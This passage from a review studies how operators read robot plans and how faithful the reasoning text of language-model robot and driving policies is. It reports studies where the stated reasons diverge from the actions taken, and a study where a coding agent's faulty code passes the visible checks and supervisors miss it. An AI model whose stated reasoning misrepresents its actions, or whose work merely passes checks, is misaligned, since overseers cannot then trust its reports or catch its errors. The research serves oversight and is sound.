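Chen, Procci and colleagues place the breakdown of a goal into tasks at level 1, so a labelled plan mainly provides level 1 information. The labels also provide a little level 2 information, since the label COLLECT on a drive to l4 shows what the drive is for. They do not show why the rover collects before it observes, or why it takes that route. The label of the next task shows what the robot intends to do, but a level 3 display would also show how likely the robot is to succeed.

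When time is short, an operator may need only two of the three levels, the proposed action and its predicted outcome. In the dark room, levels 1 and 3 would be enough for an operator to stop the robot, while the operator would learn from level 2 that the wheel needs repair.

Greater transparency should sometimes lower an operator's trust, such as when a display reveals that a robot is unreliable. Chen, Procci and colleagues distinguish misuse, when an operator accepts a wrong plan, from disuse, when an operator rejects a right one. A good display reduces both. Trust ratings can't show whether this has happened, because they may rise while operators accept more wrong plans.

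### Experiments on choosing between plans

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had participants direct a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, the agent's recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent, so someone who always accepted it would have been right only five times out of eight.

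Performance, trust and perceived usability all rose with the level of transparency, while workload and response time did not. Earlier research had found that transparency improved performance but increased workload and slowed decisions. A systematic review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, describes research in which people accepted more good proposals and rejected more bad ones, which suggests that transparency does more than make people agree with the machine.

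Later experiments with similar tasks tested which information helps. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* compared roughly level 1 information with all three levels, using a decision aid that was right 75% of the time. People used the aid more accurately with the fuller display, but information about the aid's confidence did not help. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) also found no benefit from confidence estimates in a simulated task of avoiding collisions at sea, but telling people in advance which features of the situation the aid considers improved their performance.

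*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* left out a level 1 display because such displays had consistently led to poor outcomes. This suggests that task labels alone may not serve operators well, but the evidence is indirect because people in these experiments compared vehicles by properties such as fuel consumption and did not read through a sequence of tasks.

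In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested the effects of recommendations separately from those of the supporting information. Recommendations made decisions faster and more accurate. More detailed information also made decisions faster, lowered workload and raised trust, but it improved the decisions themselves only when people also had a recommendation. The researchers had expected the information to help most when people had no recommendation. People may find such details more useful for checking a proposal than for working out their own, so it may help to show the reasons next to a proposed plan.

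### Experiments with robots

Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, studied 25 people who steered a robot arm with a joystick. The robot guessed which object the person wanted and helped move the arm towards it. One display drew a box around the robot's current guess, and another showed every candidate with a confidence score. Both displays also had spoken versions.

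With any of the four displays, the robot's guess matched the person's goal more of the time and changed less often than with no display. The displays did not differ significantly from one another, so showing the current goal was enough. Trust rose significantly only with the simple visual display in the more cluttered of two tasks, from 4.56 to 5.52 on a seven-point scale. Belsare and colleagues count changes in the robot's guess as a measure of "corrective inputs". Fewer changes are a sign of smoother cooperation, but they do not show whether people stepped in when they should have.

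*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) uses a more direct measure. Every operator watches the same recording of a robot exploring a tunnel and may intervene once. The experimenters record when the operator intervenes and where they send the robot, and simulate what would have happened next. The study compares operators with different levels of expertise, but the same method could compare different plan displays.

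In *SHRIMP*, Schroder, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a labelled plan. Thirty-five people told a two-armed robot in their own words to set a table, prepare a snack or clear a table. Each person used three interfaces. One hid the plan, and another listed high-level steps such as "pick and place", along with the arm and object involved. The full interface also let people open each step to see the individual movements, play them one by one in a simulation, and edit them.

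Compared with the hidden plan, the full interface raised ratings of control from 3.15 to 3.50 and of transparency from 4.34 to 4.77. The high-level list alone did not differ significantly from either of the others on these measures. Workload was also higher with the full interface than with the list (37.9 against 29.9), and people completed no more of the task. Because the full interface added both the detailed steps and the editing tools, the experiment can't show whether the gains came from seeing the steps or being able to change them.

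| Experiment | Change to the display | Correct decisions | Workload | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | More transparency | Better performance | No increase | Higher |
| Gegoff and colleagues | More detailed information | Better only with recommendations | Lower | Higher |
| Belsare and colleagues | The robot's guess about the person's goal | Not measured directly | Not tested | Higher with one display in one task |
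| Schroder and colleagues | Detailed steps and editing, compared with high-level steps | No difference in task success | Higher | Not measured |

None of these four experiments tested whether people could predict the robot's next action. Fisac and colleagues tested predictions, but their participants watched the robot move and had no plan to read. An operator can read the next task from a labelled plan, so a test would be more informative if the robot had just changed its plan or the display had failed.

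### When people accept a wrong plan

Operators may approve a plan too readily because it is easy to read. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* cites a meta-analysis of 89 experiments, in which transparency improved speed, error rates and situation awareness but may have made people rely too much on a system when it was wrong.

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a software assistant rather than a robot showed 248 people step-by-step plans for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or exchanging money. Three plans were correct and three had flaws. Among people who could not edit the plans, an average of about 87% trusted the correct plans and about 87% trusted the flawed ones, so reading the plans evidently did not help them tell the two apart.

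Some of this trust was partly justified. The study counted a plan for repaying a credit card as flawed, but when the assistant carried it out automatically, the result was correct 78% of the time. Trust in the currency plan was not justified, because automatic execution of the original plan never succeeded. The plan put two transactions into a single step, and the software carried out only one of them. Even so, 80% to 89% of people trusted it.

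Software developers make similar mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to supervise a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code which still passed the visible checks. The participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A robot operator could miss a fault in the same way if a plan reaches its goal in simulation but breaks a requirement the simulation does not check. Unlike a programmer, the operator may not be able to undo the result.

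### Remedies and their measured effects

*Plan-Then-Execute* found that letting people edit the plan did not make their trust more accurate. On a five-point scale, editing raised the average quality of the currency plan from 2.0 to between 2.3 and 2.4, but it lowered the quality of all three correct plans. Editing also made the work more demanding. Involving people while the assistant carried out the plan was more useful in one case, a trip to Japan for which the assistant had a correct plan but often chose an unsuitable itinerary. Among people who had not edited that plan, checking each step raised the success rate from 6% to 23%.

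Explanations had a clearer effect in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025). Thirty people judged plans for a robot that moved balls between rooms. They judged an average of 1.76 out of 2 plans correctly with explanations and 1.52 without. But people gave their judgements after reading explanations that stated whether the plan was correct. The result therefore supports giving operators the verdict of a reliable plan checker, but provides little evidence about explanations that leave the checking to them. When people could ask for a revised plan instead of getting explanations, they judged an average of 1.38 correctly, which was not significantly different from 1.52. Chen, Yang and colleagues suspect that some people trusted the revised plan simply because they had had a chance to change it.

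Explanations seem to help more when they make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking an answer took less effort than solving the problem. Task labels could reduce that effort, because an operator can check four tasks faster than forty movements. The labels only help with errors visible at the task level, such as a missing delivery.

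Another remedy makes people think before they can approve a plan. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested this with 214 people who reviewed AI plans and drafts for writing tasks. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth had no extra questions. The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty outputs, but only its difference from the "what if" group was significant. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the odds of a correct judgement were lower with the assumption questions than with no extra questions (odds ratio 0.45). Ghosh and colleagues recommend the assumption questions, but their results do not show that operators would do better with them than with the plan alone.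 *AI Watchdog* also reports a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatry, in which three interventions of this kind did not reduce bias.

Seeing a task fail may make people more careful for a short time. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a single success can make people careless again. People also fixed more hidden faults in the second half of the study (51%) than in the first (28%). This may be because they had seen the results of their earlier work or because they had more practice, and the study had no group without feedback to separate the two effects.

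### How much detail to show

The right amount of detail depends partly on how many robots one person supervises. If a robot can work unattended for a time N and then needs attention for a time I, one person can look after about

N / I + 1

robots, provided they do not need help at the same moment. With nine minutes of unattended work and one minute of attention, that makes ten robots. If a longer plan display raises the attention time to three minutes, it makes four. A display that prevents failures can also increase N, so the extra reading time may pay off.

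Labels give the operator much less to read. In SHRIMP, one "pick and place" step stands for nine low-level steps, so the plan for a robot that puts two cups and a bowl into a box has three high-level steps or 27 low-level ones. For eight such robots, the operator would have to read 24 lines instead of 216. The capture-the-flag experiments show that people can direct eight simulated robots with plays, but they don't show how many physical robots a person can safely supervise. For a larger team, a single label, such as "search the north wing", may have to cover a whole group of robots, while someone who supervises one robot often has time to read its action list.

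How much detail helps also depends on time pressure. In Belsare and colleagues' study, 52% of people preferred the detailed visual display in the simple task, but only 16% did in the cluttered one. In SHRIMP, the detailed interface significantly increased workload only in the easiest task. The studies differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the contrasting results is that Belsare's participants had to read the display while steering the arm, whereas SHRIMP's had up to ten minutes to plan before the robot moved. A difficult task therefore calls for more detail during planning and perhaps less during execution.

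Operators need the action list when a label such as "darken the room" covers methods they would not accept. They also need it when a robot stops halfway through a task, when no existing play fits, or when exact positions matter. One SHRIMP participant found it much easier to enter an object's position than to describe it in words. An operator who may be blamed for an approved plan has another reason to look at the steps.

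A display could show only the labels by default and open the action list when an action has a side effect that the operator has not approved. In the dark room example, the planner could detect that breaking the bulb deletes the fact "bulb-intact" and prompt the operator to confirm before the robot acts. These warnings would take little of the operator's time if they were rare. But if the robot model has no fact about the state of the bulb, the planner cannot detect the side effect, and the operator will see only "darken the room".

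## Plan labels written by language models and learned robot policies

The methods so far rely on a planner with a symbolic model of the robot, and on task labels supplied by people or by a model trained on their answers. In many robots of 2025 and 2026, a language model instead breaks the job into steps, a learned policy produces the movements, and the same networks that control the robot generate the text that an operator reads. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes general-purpose AI models as astonishingly good at running robots, but adds that people can only use a robot if they can predict its behaviour. A robot that acts as intended in 99% of its movements still makes 100 mistakes in a day of 10,000 movements.

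Text generated by a language model could help operators predict what a robot will do, because the robot can label every step of its plan without asking anyone. But operators need faithful labels, which reflect what actually produced the robot's action, and a fluent sentence may not be faithful.

### Three ways to direct a robot

Developers connect language models to robots in three main ways. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and produces movement.

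| Design | Input | Output | Readable label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with a planner or checker | An instruction and a symbolic description of the robot's actions | A list of named actions, or a goal for which a planner finds the actions | The action names and any task labels the language model adds |
| Reasoning model with a separate policy | An instruction and camera images | Subtasks in words, which the policy turns into motor commands | The subtask |
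| A single VLA that writes before it acts | An instruction and camera images | Text, then movement | The text |

When a language model is used with a planner or checker, it translates a request such as "darken the room" into PDDL. Each action name starts a fixed routine on the robot, so "press-switch" is a faithful label for the movement that follows. If the language model also adds the task label "darken the room", that label doesn't affect what the robot does.

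Google DeepMind's current models can pair a reasoning model with a separate policy, an arrangement that SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) describes as common in humanoid robots. Hansen and Xu, in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, call ER 2 a "high-level brain" that plans multi-step tasks and passes the movement to any VLA. It can also call developer-defined functions, which could include a plan checker. According to Google DeepMind (2026), ER 2 can plan tasks lasting several minutes, and the same family includes a VLA that controls whole humanoids. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, introduced a newer VLA in November. The policy receives each subtask as an instruction, so the subtask normally affects the movement. But the policy learned what "put the cup away" means from examples, and that meaning may differ from what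 the operator has in mind.

DeepThinkVLA, a model for robot arms, uses one network to write text and produce movements. It writes a few sentences about the objects on the table and the next motion, produces ten small movements, and then writes new text. Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model from NVIDIA, writes one sentence with a decision and a reason before it produces a path for the car.

### What a program can check in a symbolic plan

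A program can check a symbolic plan without relying on the model that wrote it. It simulates the plan one action at a time and rejects it if a precondition does not hold or the final state does not satisfy the goal. One pass through the plan is enough, so checking a plan is much faster than finding one.

Suppose the rover is at l4 next to a resource, and the goal is to get the resource to the storage area at l3. A language model writes a three-action plan.

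| Action | Preconditions | State before the action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive from l4 to l3 | Rover at l4 | Rover at l4, resource at l4 | Passes |
| Load the resource at l3 | Rover at l3, resource at l3 | Rover at l3, resource at l4 | Fails |
| Unload the resource at l3 | Rover at l3, resource on board | Not reached | Not checked |

The checker rejects the plan and reports that the resource is not at l3. The language model can use this message to put the actions in the right order: load, drive, unload. Every precondition now holds, and the final state satisfies the goal.

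The revised plan can still fail, because the checker tests it only against the description. If someone has already taken the resource from l4, the description is wrong, but the plan still passes. The same happens if rubble blocks the route to l3 and the description lists that route as open.

A language model can also introduce errors into the description. If it leaves "bulb-intact" out of the goal for the dark room, the checker will approve the plan that breaks the bulb. If it writes both the action descriptions and the plan, a successful check shows only that the two are consistent. It is therefore safer for a person to write or review the action descriptions, which they need to do only once per robot rather than for every plan.

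The check does not cover task labels either. The language model could label all three rover actions OBSERVE, and the plan would still pass. A developer can expose wrong labels by defining each task by its result, for example by requiring that any group of actions labelled STORE ends with a resource in the storage area. This would not expose a label that is too broad, such as "darken the room".

#### Correcting the description with help from others

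A second observer can sometimes supply a fact that the robot lacks. *UNCAP* (Bhatt, Siva and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for self-driving cars that tell each other in words what they see. *Neurosymbolic planning using natural language communication for cooperative autonomous vehicles* (Bhatt and Li, October 2026) gives the example of a parked truck that hides an approaching car. A nearby vehicle with a better view can report the car's position and speed.

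Each vehicle first broadcasts only its own position and velocity. The receiving car then picks the neighbours that are within a set distance and meet the condition

(g − p) · v > 0

where g is the place the receiving car is heading for, p is the neighbour's position and v is its velocity. The condition selects neighbours that are moving towards that place. They describe what they see and attach confidence scores, which the method adjusts to match how often such detections are correct. The receiving car favours messages that reduce its own uncertainty. Finally, a vision-language model reads the combined description and produces a decision such as "merge", "wait" or "yield", with another confidence score.

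In a driving simulator, Bhatt and colleagues report a 31% higher driving safety score and a 63% reduction in the data sent, so the messages probably influence the decisions. But these averages cannot show whether a particular "yield" was a response to the message about the hidden car or to something else in the scene. Testing that would require changing the message and seeing whether the decision changes.

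### How text and movement can come apart

In a model that writes before it acts, the probability of a text z and a movement a, given the observation o, is

π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) · π(a | z, o)

The last factor contains both the text z and the observation o, so the network can compute the movement directly from the observation without using the text. The text and the movement will often still agree, because both depend on the same observation. A car's network may output "slow down for the pedestrian" and slow the car because cars in its training data usually slowed at that speed and distance from a junction.

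In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. Their strictest definition of faithfulness requires the observation to affect the movement only through the reasoning text. If someone changes "keep lane" to "turn right" in that text, the car has to turn right, even if the camera images favour staying in the lane.

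This standard is too strict for task labels. A robot arm needs its camera to find the handle of a cup, and no sensible label contains the handle's coordinates. The label only needs to determine which task the robot carries out, and the details of the movement can depend on the camera image.

### Tests on driving models

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a driving model with different information removed. The full version received camera images and data on the car's speed, recent path and route, and it wrote an explanation before planning. The researchers scored the plans against recorded human driving and in a simulation where the car followed the model's plans.

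| Version | Score against human driving | Score in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| No explanation | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| No explanation and no images | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Explanation and images, but no speed, path or route | 54.56 | 79.19 |
| Full version with a contradictory decision in the explanation | 92.39 | 92.17 |

For the last row, the researchers replaced the decision in the model's explanation with an incompatible one from another scene, and the scores barely changed. This result alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rest of the explanation still supported the original decision and the scores don't measure how far the path moved. But together with the other rows, it suggests that the model mostly continued from its speed and recent path. When Song and colleagues reversed the sideways part of that recent path, the model planned a turn in the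 wrong direction in every case they inspected, while its text still gave reasons for turning the correct way.

A planner that does equally well without cameras is an extreme case, so the result may not apply to models that use their images. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four existing models by editing the text each had written and letting it produce the path again. Any change in wording might disturb a network slightly, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

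effect = distance(edited path, original path) − distance(paraphrase path, original path)

The distance is the average gap between matching points on two paths. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. These are the results in metres:

| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Text replaced with filler | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
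|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing text than to text with a different meaning. When the researchers rewrote ORION's decision, its path changed no more than it did after a paraphrase. Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to meaning, but its largest change was only about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. That is a demanding comparison, because blanking the cameras removes the car's view of the road. The rewritten decision moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by about 2.1 metres, which can matter a great deal on a road.

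#### Agreement is not influence

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the car went to the side named in the text when they did not alter the text. AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202 cases on one dataset and 66 of 74 on the other. Alpamayo-1.5 did so in 71 of 155 cases, which is no better than chance, and the older Alpamayo-R1 did so in 59 of 121.

Alpamayo-1.5's text thus had more influence than AutoVLA's, but its labels were less accurate. An operator could usually predict AutoVLA's turns from its text but could hardly change them by editing it. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which may determine both the text and the path. Editing Alpamayo-1.5's text can move the car, but the original text is little help in predicting which side the car will end up on.

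Some of Alpamayo's mismatches may come from how the researchers measured direction. They judged it by where the path ended, but Alpamayo's sentences include small manoeuvres such as "nudge right". On a road that bends left, a car can nudge right around an obstacle and still finish to the left of where it started.

In another test, the researchers digitally removed from the images the object that a model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck. The new text never gave the missing object as a reason, so the text depended on the images. But the path did not always match the new decision. A label can therefore describe the surroundings correctly and still be wrong about what the car will do.

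### A robot arm that responds to its text

The driving results do not hold for every robot. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested DeepThinkVLA on ten simulated tabletop tasks set in the same scene. They swapped the names of objects in the instruction, in the robot's own text, or in both, so that "turn on the stove" could become "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran each combination 600 times.

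| Instruction | Robot's text | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong objects | Correct | 59.3% |

When the robot was given a wrong instruction, correct text raised its success rate by 47.8 percentage points, and all ten tasks improved (p = 0.001). The camera images fitted every task equally well, so only the text could have identified the original task. This is strong evidence that the text influenced the robot's movement, but it was not the only influence. Success was still 38 points below the normal rate, while Trinh and colleagues had predicted a gap of 5 to 15 points.

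In the second row of the table, the text named the wrong objects throughout, but the arm still completed the correct task about three times out of four. A person reading along who stopped the robot whenever the text looked wrong would have interrupted many successful runs.

Trinh and colleagues had earlier swapped object names in the robot's text on four sets of tasks. Success fell by 19.3 points where only language determined the goal, but by 3.2 to 6.2 points on the other three sets, where the scene or the similarity of the tasks made the text less important. This may partly explain the contrast with driving, because a car's speed, route and surroundings often leave only one sensible path. Text probably has the most influence when several tasks are possible, which is also when an operator most needs a label. But the robot and driving models differ in many other ways, and no experiment has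 compared them under the same conditions.

### Making labels more faithful

Training can strengthen the link between text and movement. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025) tested models when a robot's movements played out differently than they had in training. The performance of a model that had learned to write reasoning from examples fell by 32.0 percentage points, almost the same as the 31.6-point drop for a model with no reasoning. The researchers conclude that the text helps only if training also rewards the robot for completing the task.

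Other results are less clear. Alpamayo-1.5 received additional reward training that Alpamayo-R1 did not. Its path responded more to the meaning of its text, but its stated directions were no more accurate. Song and colleagues tried similar training and found no improvement in the link between text and path. Foutter and colleagues had people review 200 Alpamayo samples and found that reward training often improved the path even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse, so a model with better driving scores may not have better labels.

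Foutter and colleagues trained another model, Pinocchio, to judge whether a driving model's output is consistent. It checks five links:

- whether the scene description fits the images
- whether the reason fits the description
- whether the decision fits the reason
- whether the movement fits the decision
- whether the movement fits the reason

Using these judgements as rewards raised Foutter and colleagues' measure of faithfulness by 18% compared with training on path accuracy alone, and by 4% compared with an existing method that rewards agreement between text and action. The car also responded to rare, artificially created situations 1.6 times as strongly as an existing model did. They acknowledge that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't prove it, because a model can pass all five checks and still compute its movement without using the text.

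*Do What You Say* (2025) takes a different approach, comparing the written plan with the robot's actions while it is running. It defines the problem as a mismatch between the text and the physical outcome. Removing that mismatch would help an operator predict what the robot will do next, but would not necessarily let them correct the robot by editing the text, which only works if the text influences the movement.

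Training on text can also change how a robot acts without the text explaining any particular action. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) found that driving models became more cautious when their training examples included reasoning about what might have happened otherwise. The training changed the models' general behavior, but this finding does not show that a sentence about a cyclist made the car brake for that cyclist.

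#### Labels inside the decision

A label is more reliable if the planner has to use it to make the decision. Kenny, Tomov and Shah (2024) built such a system, CW-Net, with colleagues at MIT and the self-driving company Motional. CW-Net makes concepts that people understand, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", part of the calculation that produces the car's decision. Zewe (2026), in *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, reports that the explanations helped safety drivers on a private track predict the car's behaviour more accurately. A larger simulation study with non-experts gave similar results.

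Even these labels can be wrong about the road or fail to explain what the car does. In one case that Kenny and colleagues describe, the car responded to a stopped vehicle that did not exist. The label faithfully showed what the planner had reacted to, so the driver could see that the car had misread the scene. In another case, involving a cyclist, separate backup rules stopped the car, so a label from the planner could not explain the stop. A faithful label covers only the part of the system it is connected to, and many robots have safety rules or emergency stops outside that part.

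### Language models as substitute labellers

A language model can also label plans that another system produced, replacing the people Zhang and colleagues asked. The model's task is then to predict what an observer would think, and its label doesn't have to show how the robot chose its action.

In 2023, Verma and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 20 short scenarios covering explicable, legible, predictable and deliberately unclear behaviour. GPT-4's answers did not differ significantly from those of 100 people, but with only 20 scenarios, the test could have missed a fairly large difference.

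They then added a sentence stating that the observer could not see the robot. This made "can't say" the correct answer, but GPT-4 got 19 of the 20 scenarios wrong. It apparently based its answers on the plan in the prompt, not on what the observer knew. When 20 people watched a blurred video of one scenario, 75% answered correctly. A version of GPT-4 that could process images responded that it could not see the robot but still gave the wrong answer.

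Verma and colleagues also found that GPT-4 changed its answers when they asked the same question ten times. This is less worrying because they had set the randomness of its output to the maximum, a setting no robot would need.

More recent studies have given language models easier labelling tasks. Song and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write explanations for about 50,000 driving examples, and experts who reviewed roughly 5,000 of them found only two that needed redoing. But GPT-4.1 received the exact positions of nearby objects and the path the driver went on to take, so it was explaining a known action, whereas Zhang and colleagues' labellers saw only the plan so far. Manalu and colleagues used Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from 2026, to sort driving explanations into decisions such as "stop" or "left", which requires understanding a sentence but not predicting what a person expects.

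Extra information can make a language model a worse substitute for a human labeller. If the prompt mentions the damaged wheel, the model may judge it sensible for the robot to break the bulb, while the person in the room still expects it to use the switch. The prompt should therefore contain only what the observer knows. Developers can add the hidden fact to the prompt to check whether the labels change, and they can compare a sample of the labels with those of real observers. They need several observers, because a single answer from the model cannot show that half of them would have disagreed.

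## Keeping expected behaviour safe

A robot can predict perfectly what people expect and still do harm, because people who do not know about a risk may expect something dangerous. Suppose a robot has to pass a cup to a person across a table, with a full glass of water in front of its arm. The person expects the robot to put the cup down next to them, not realising that the arm cannot reach that far without tipping over the glass. The most explicable plan therefore spills the water.

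In the dark room example, the plan people expected was harmless, and giving explicability more weight protected the light bulb, but in the table example it makes an accident more likely. Zhang and colleagues' formula adds a plan's cost to α times its distance from the expected plan, so a spill counts only as an added cost. If a spill adds 50 to the cost of the expected plan, and an otherwise equally good safe plan is at a distance of 1 from it, the robot will spill the water whenever α is above 50.

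### A limit on what the robot may give up

*Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2023) replaces the weight with a limit. In its example, a robot handing over a box can put it close to the person, with a small risk of tipping over a cup, or further away. If the cup is empty, the robot should put the box close, as the person expects. If the cup is full, a spill could cause an electric shock, so the robot should put the box further away. The person may not notice the difference between the two situations.

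Because actions can have uncertain outcomes, the robot needs a policy, which assigns an action to every state, instead of a fixed sequence of actions. Each action earns a reward. The return V is the total reward the robot can expect from a given state onwards, with later rewards usually counting less. The robot model and the expected model share the same states and actions, but they may differ in the rewards, the outcomes of actions and how much later rewards count. The robot looks for the policy π that

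maximises V_H(π, s), subject to V_R(π, s) ≥ δ · V_R*(s) in every state s

where V_H is the return in the expected model, V_R is the return in the robot model, and V_R* is the highest possible return in the robot model. The designer chooses δ, which is above 0 and at most 1. If the highest possible return is 100 and δ is 0.9, the robot can give up at most 10 to meet expectations. V_H serves as the measure of explicability because Hanni and colleagues assume a rational observer, who expects a policy more the better it looks in the expected model.

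A designer can choose δ by comparing harmless policies with dangerous ones. In one simulated world, the best path along the edge of a cliff has a return of 94, and the longest safe detour has a return of 90. Falling off the cliff lowers the return far more, so a δ of 90/94, or about 0.957, allows every safe detour but no falls.

This works only if dangerous policies have clearly lower returns than harmless ones. Suppose the highest possible return is 100. A slow but harmless policy might have a return of 90, and a fast policy with a 1% chance of an accident that subtracts 1,000 from the return might have the same expected return. A δ of 0.9 allows both. The formula also assumes that returns are not negative. If the highest possible return were −100, a δ of 0.9 would require a return of at least −90, which no policy could achieve.

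### How the search stays within the limit

Even a small cliff world with 16 states and four actions per state has 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, policies. Hanni and colleagues first remove actions that no permitted policy can contain. For each action in each state, they calculate the return in the robot model if the robot takes that action once and then behaves optimally. If this return is below the limit, they delete the action from that state. In the small cliff world, this leaves 256 policies at δ = 1, about 262,000 at δ = 0.95, and around a billion at δ = 0.90.

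A tree search then explores what is left:

1. Start with the optimal policy in the robot model, which always satisfies the limit.
2. Create new policies by changing the action in one state to one that is no better in the robot model.
3. Drop any new policy that falls below the limit in any state. All policies further down that branch would be at least as bad, so the search can ignore them too.
4. Among the permitted policies, keep those that no other permitted policy beats in the expected model. To beat a policy, another must do at least as well in every state and better in at least one.

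The result is usually a set of policies, because the more explicable policy may differ between starting states. Hanni and colleagues prove that the tree search finds the whole set, but it is slow. In the small cliff world with δ = 0.90, it took about 90 minutes on a laptop.

They also offer a greedy search, which took less than a second. It starts from the same policy and accepts only changes that don't lower the return in the expected model and don't break the limit. They state a theorem that this search always returns one of the unbeaten policies, but a small example contradicts it. Suppose the highest possible return is 100, the limit requires at least 90, and the robot can make two changes, one after the other, that each lower this return by 6. Only one change fits within the limit. The earlier change raises the return in the expected model by 1 and the later one by 5. If the search considers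 the earlier change first, it accepts that change and then has to reject the later one. It never undoes a change that made the policy more explicable, so it ends with a gain of 1 when 5 was possible. The resulting policy is less explicable than it could be, but it is no less safe because it still satisfies the limit.

For larger problems, Hanni and colleagues group similar states and assign one action to each group. The guarantees then hold only if that action is right for every state in the group. For example, a robot that treated full and empty glasses as similar would lose the most important distinction.

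### Tests of the limit

In the cliff worlds, the robot can drive along the edge without slipping, and its optimal policy does so. The person thinks it might fall and expects it to stay as far away as possible. With the limit, the robot kept some distance from the edge without taking the full detour. In another simulation, the robot had to collect two coins in a cave while avoiding a monster. Its optimal policy collected both coins but stayed close to the monster, while the expected policy kept well away and collected only one. With δ = 0.90, the robot collected both and kept its distance, although its path was longer.

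In all of these simulations, the person overestimates the danger. The simulations show that the limit stops a robot from wasting too much effort on meeting cautious expectations, but they do not test whether the limit protects people who underestimate a risk.

A demonstration with a physical robot did include such a risk. The robot had to bring a napkin to a dining table, and the user expected it to put the napkin next to the plate. The user did not know that a vase of water restricted the arm's movement. In the robot model, the best policy was to leave the napkin next to the vase, away from the user. With δ = 0.85, the robot drove its whole base closer to the user and put the napkin next to the plate. With δ = 0.80, it moved the vase out of the way first. Both policies put the napkin where the user expected without tipping over the vase. This suggests that a robot often does not have to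 choose between safety and explicability if it can look for a third option.

### Learning expectations from people's choices

Safe Explicable Planning needs a complete expected model, which is rarely available. Gong and Zhang (2022), in *Explicable Policy Search*, replace it with a substitute reward that a program learns from people's answers. People see two short clips of the robot's behaviour and say which one they would expect more. The learning program assumes that

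P(a person picks clip 1) = exp(U₁) / (exp(U₁) + exp(U₂))

where U₁ and U₂ are the total substitute rewards of the two clips. If U₁ is 2 and U₂ is 1, the person picks the first clip with a probability of 0.73. Training adjusts the substitute reward until it predicts people's choices as well as possible.

In theory, the substitute reward for an action equals the log probability that the person expects the action plus the log probability that they expect its outcome. A clip of a car that brakes and slides can therefore get a low score because the person did not expect the braking or did not expect the slide. The robot does not need to learn which, so it has much less to learn than if it had to reconstruct the person's whole model.

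The robot then maximises its task reward plus λ times the substitute reward. Gong and Zhang add two more terms that reward randomness, one in the robot's choices and one in its surroundings. Where outcomes are more random, the choice of action matters less, so the robot's behaviour is more likely to match what people expect even if its policy differs. Rewarding randomness is questionable when the robot works near something it could spill, such as a full glass.

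#### Braking on a slippery road

Gong and Zhang tested the method with a simulated car on a sleety day. The car in front slows suddenly, and because the road is slippery, changing lanes is more effective than braking. Of 14 participants, 12 expected braking to work well, a mistake that could cause a crash.

A car trained only on the task reward changed lanes at once. A car trained only on people's answers braked, stayed in its lane and came dangerously close to the car in front. With the combined reward, the car braked first and then changed lanes. Eleven new participants rated this behaviour 7.6 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.0 for changing lanes at once and 5.9 for only braking. The ratings differed significantly overall (p = 0.037), but Gong and Zhang do not report which pairs of averages differed.

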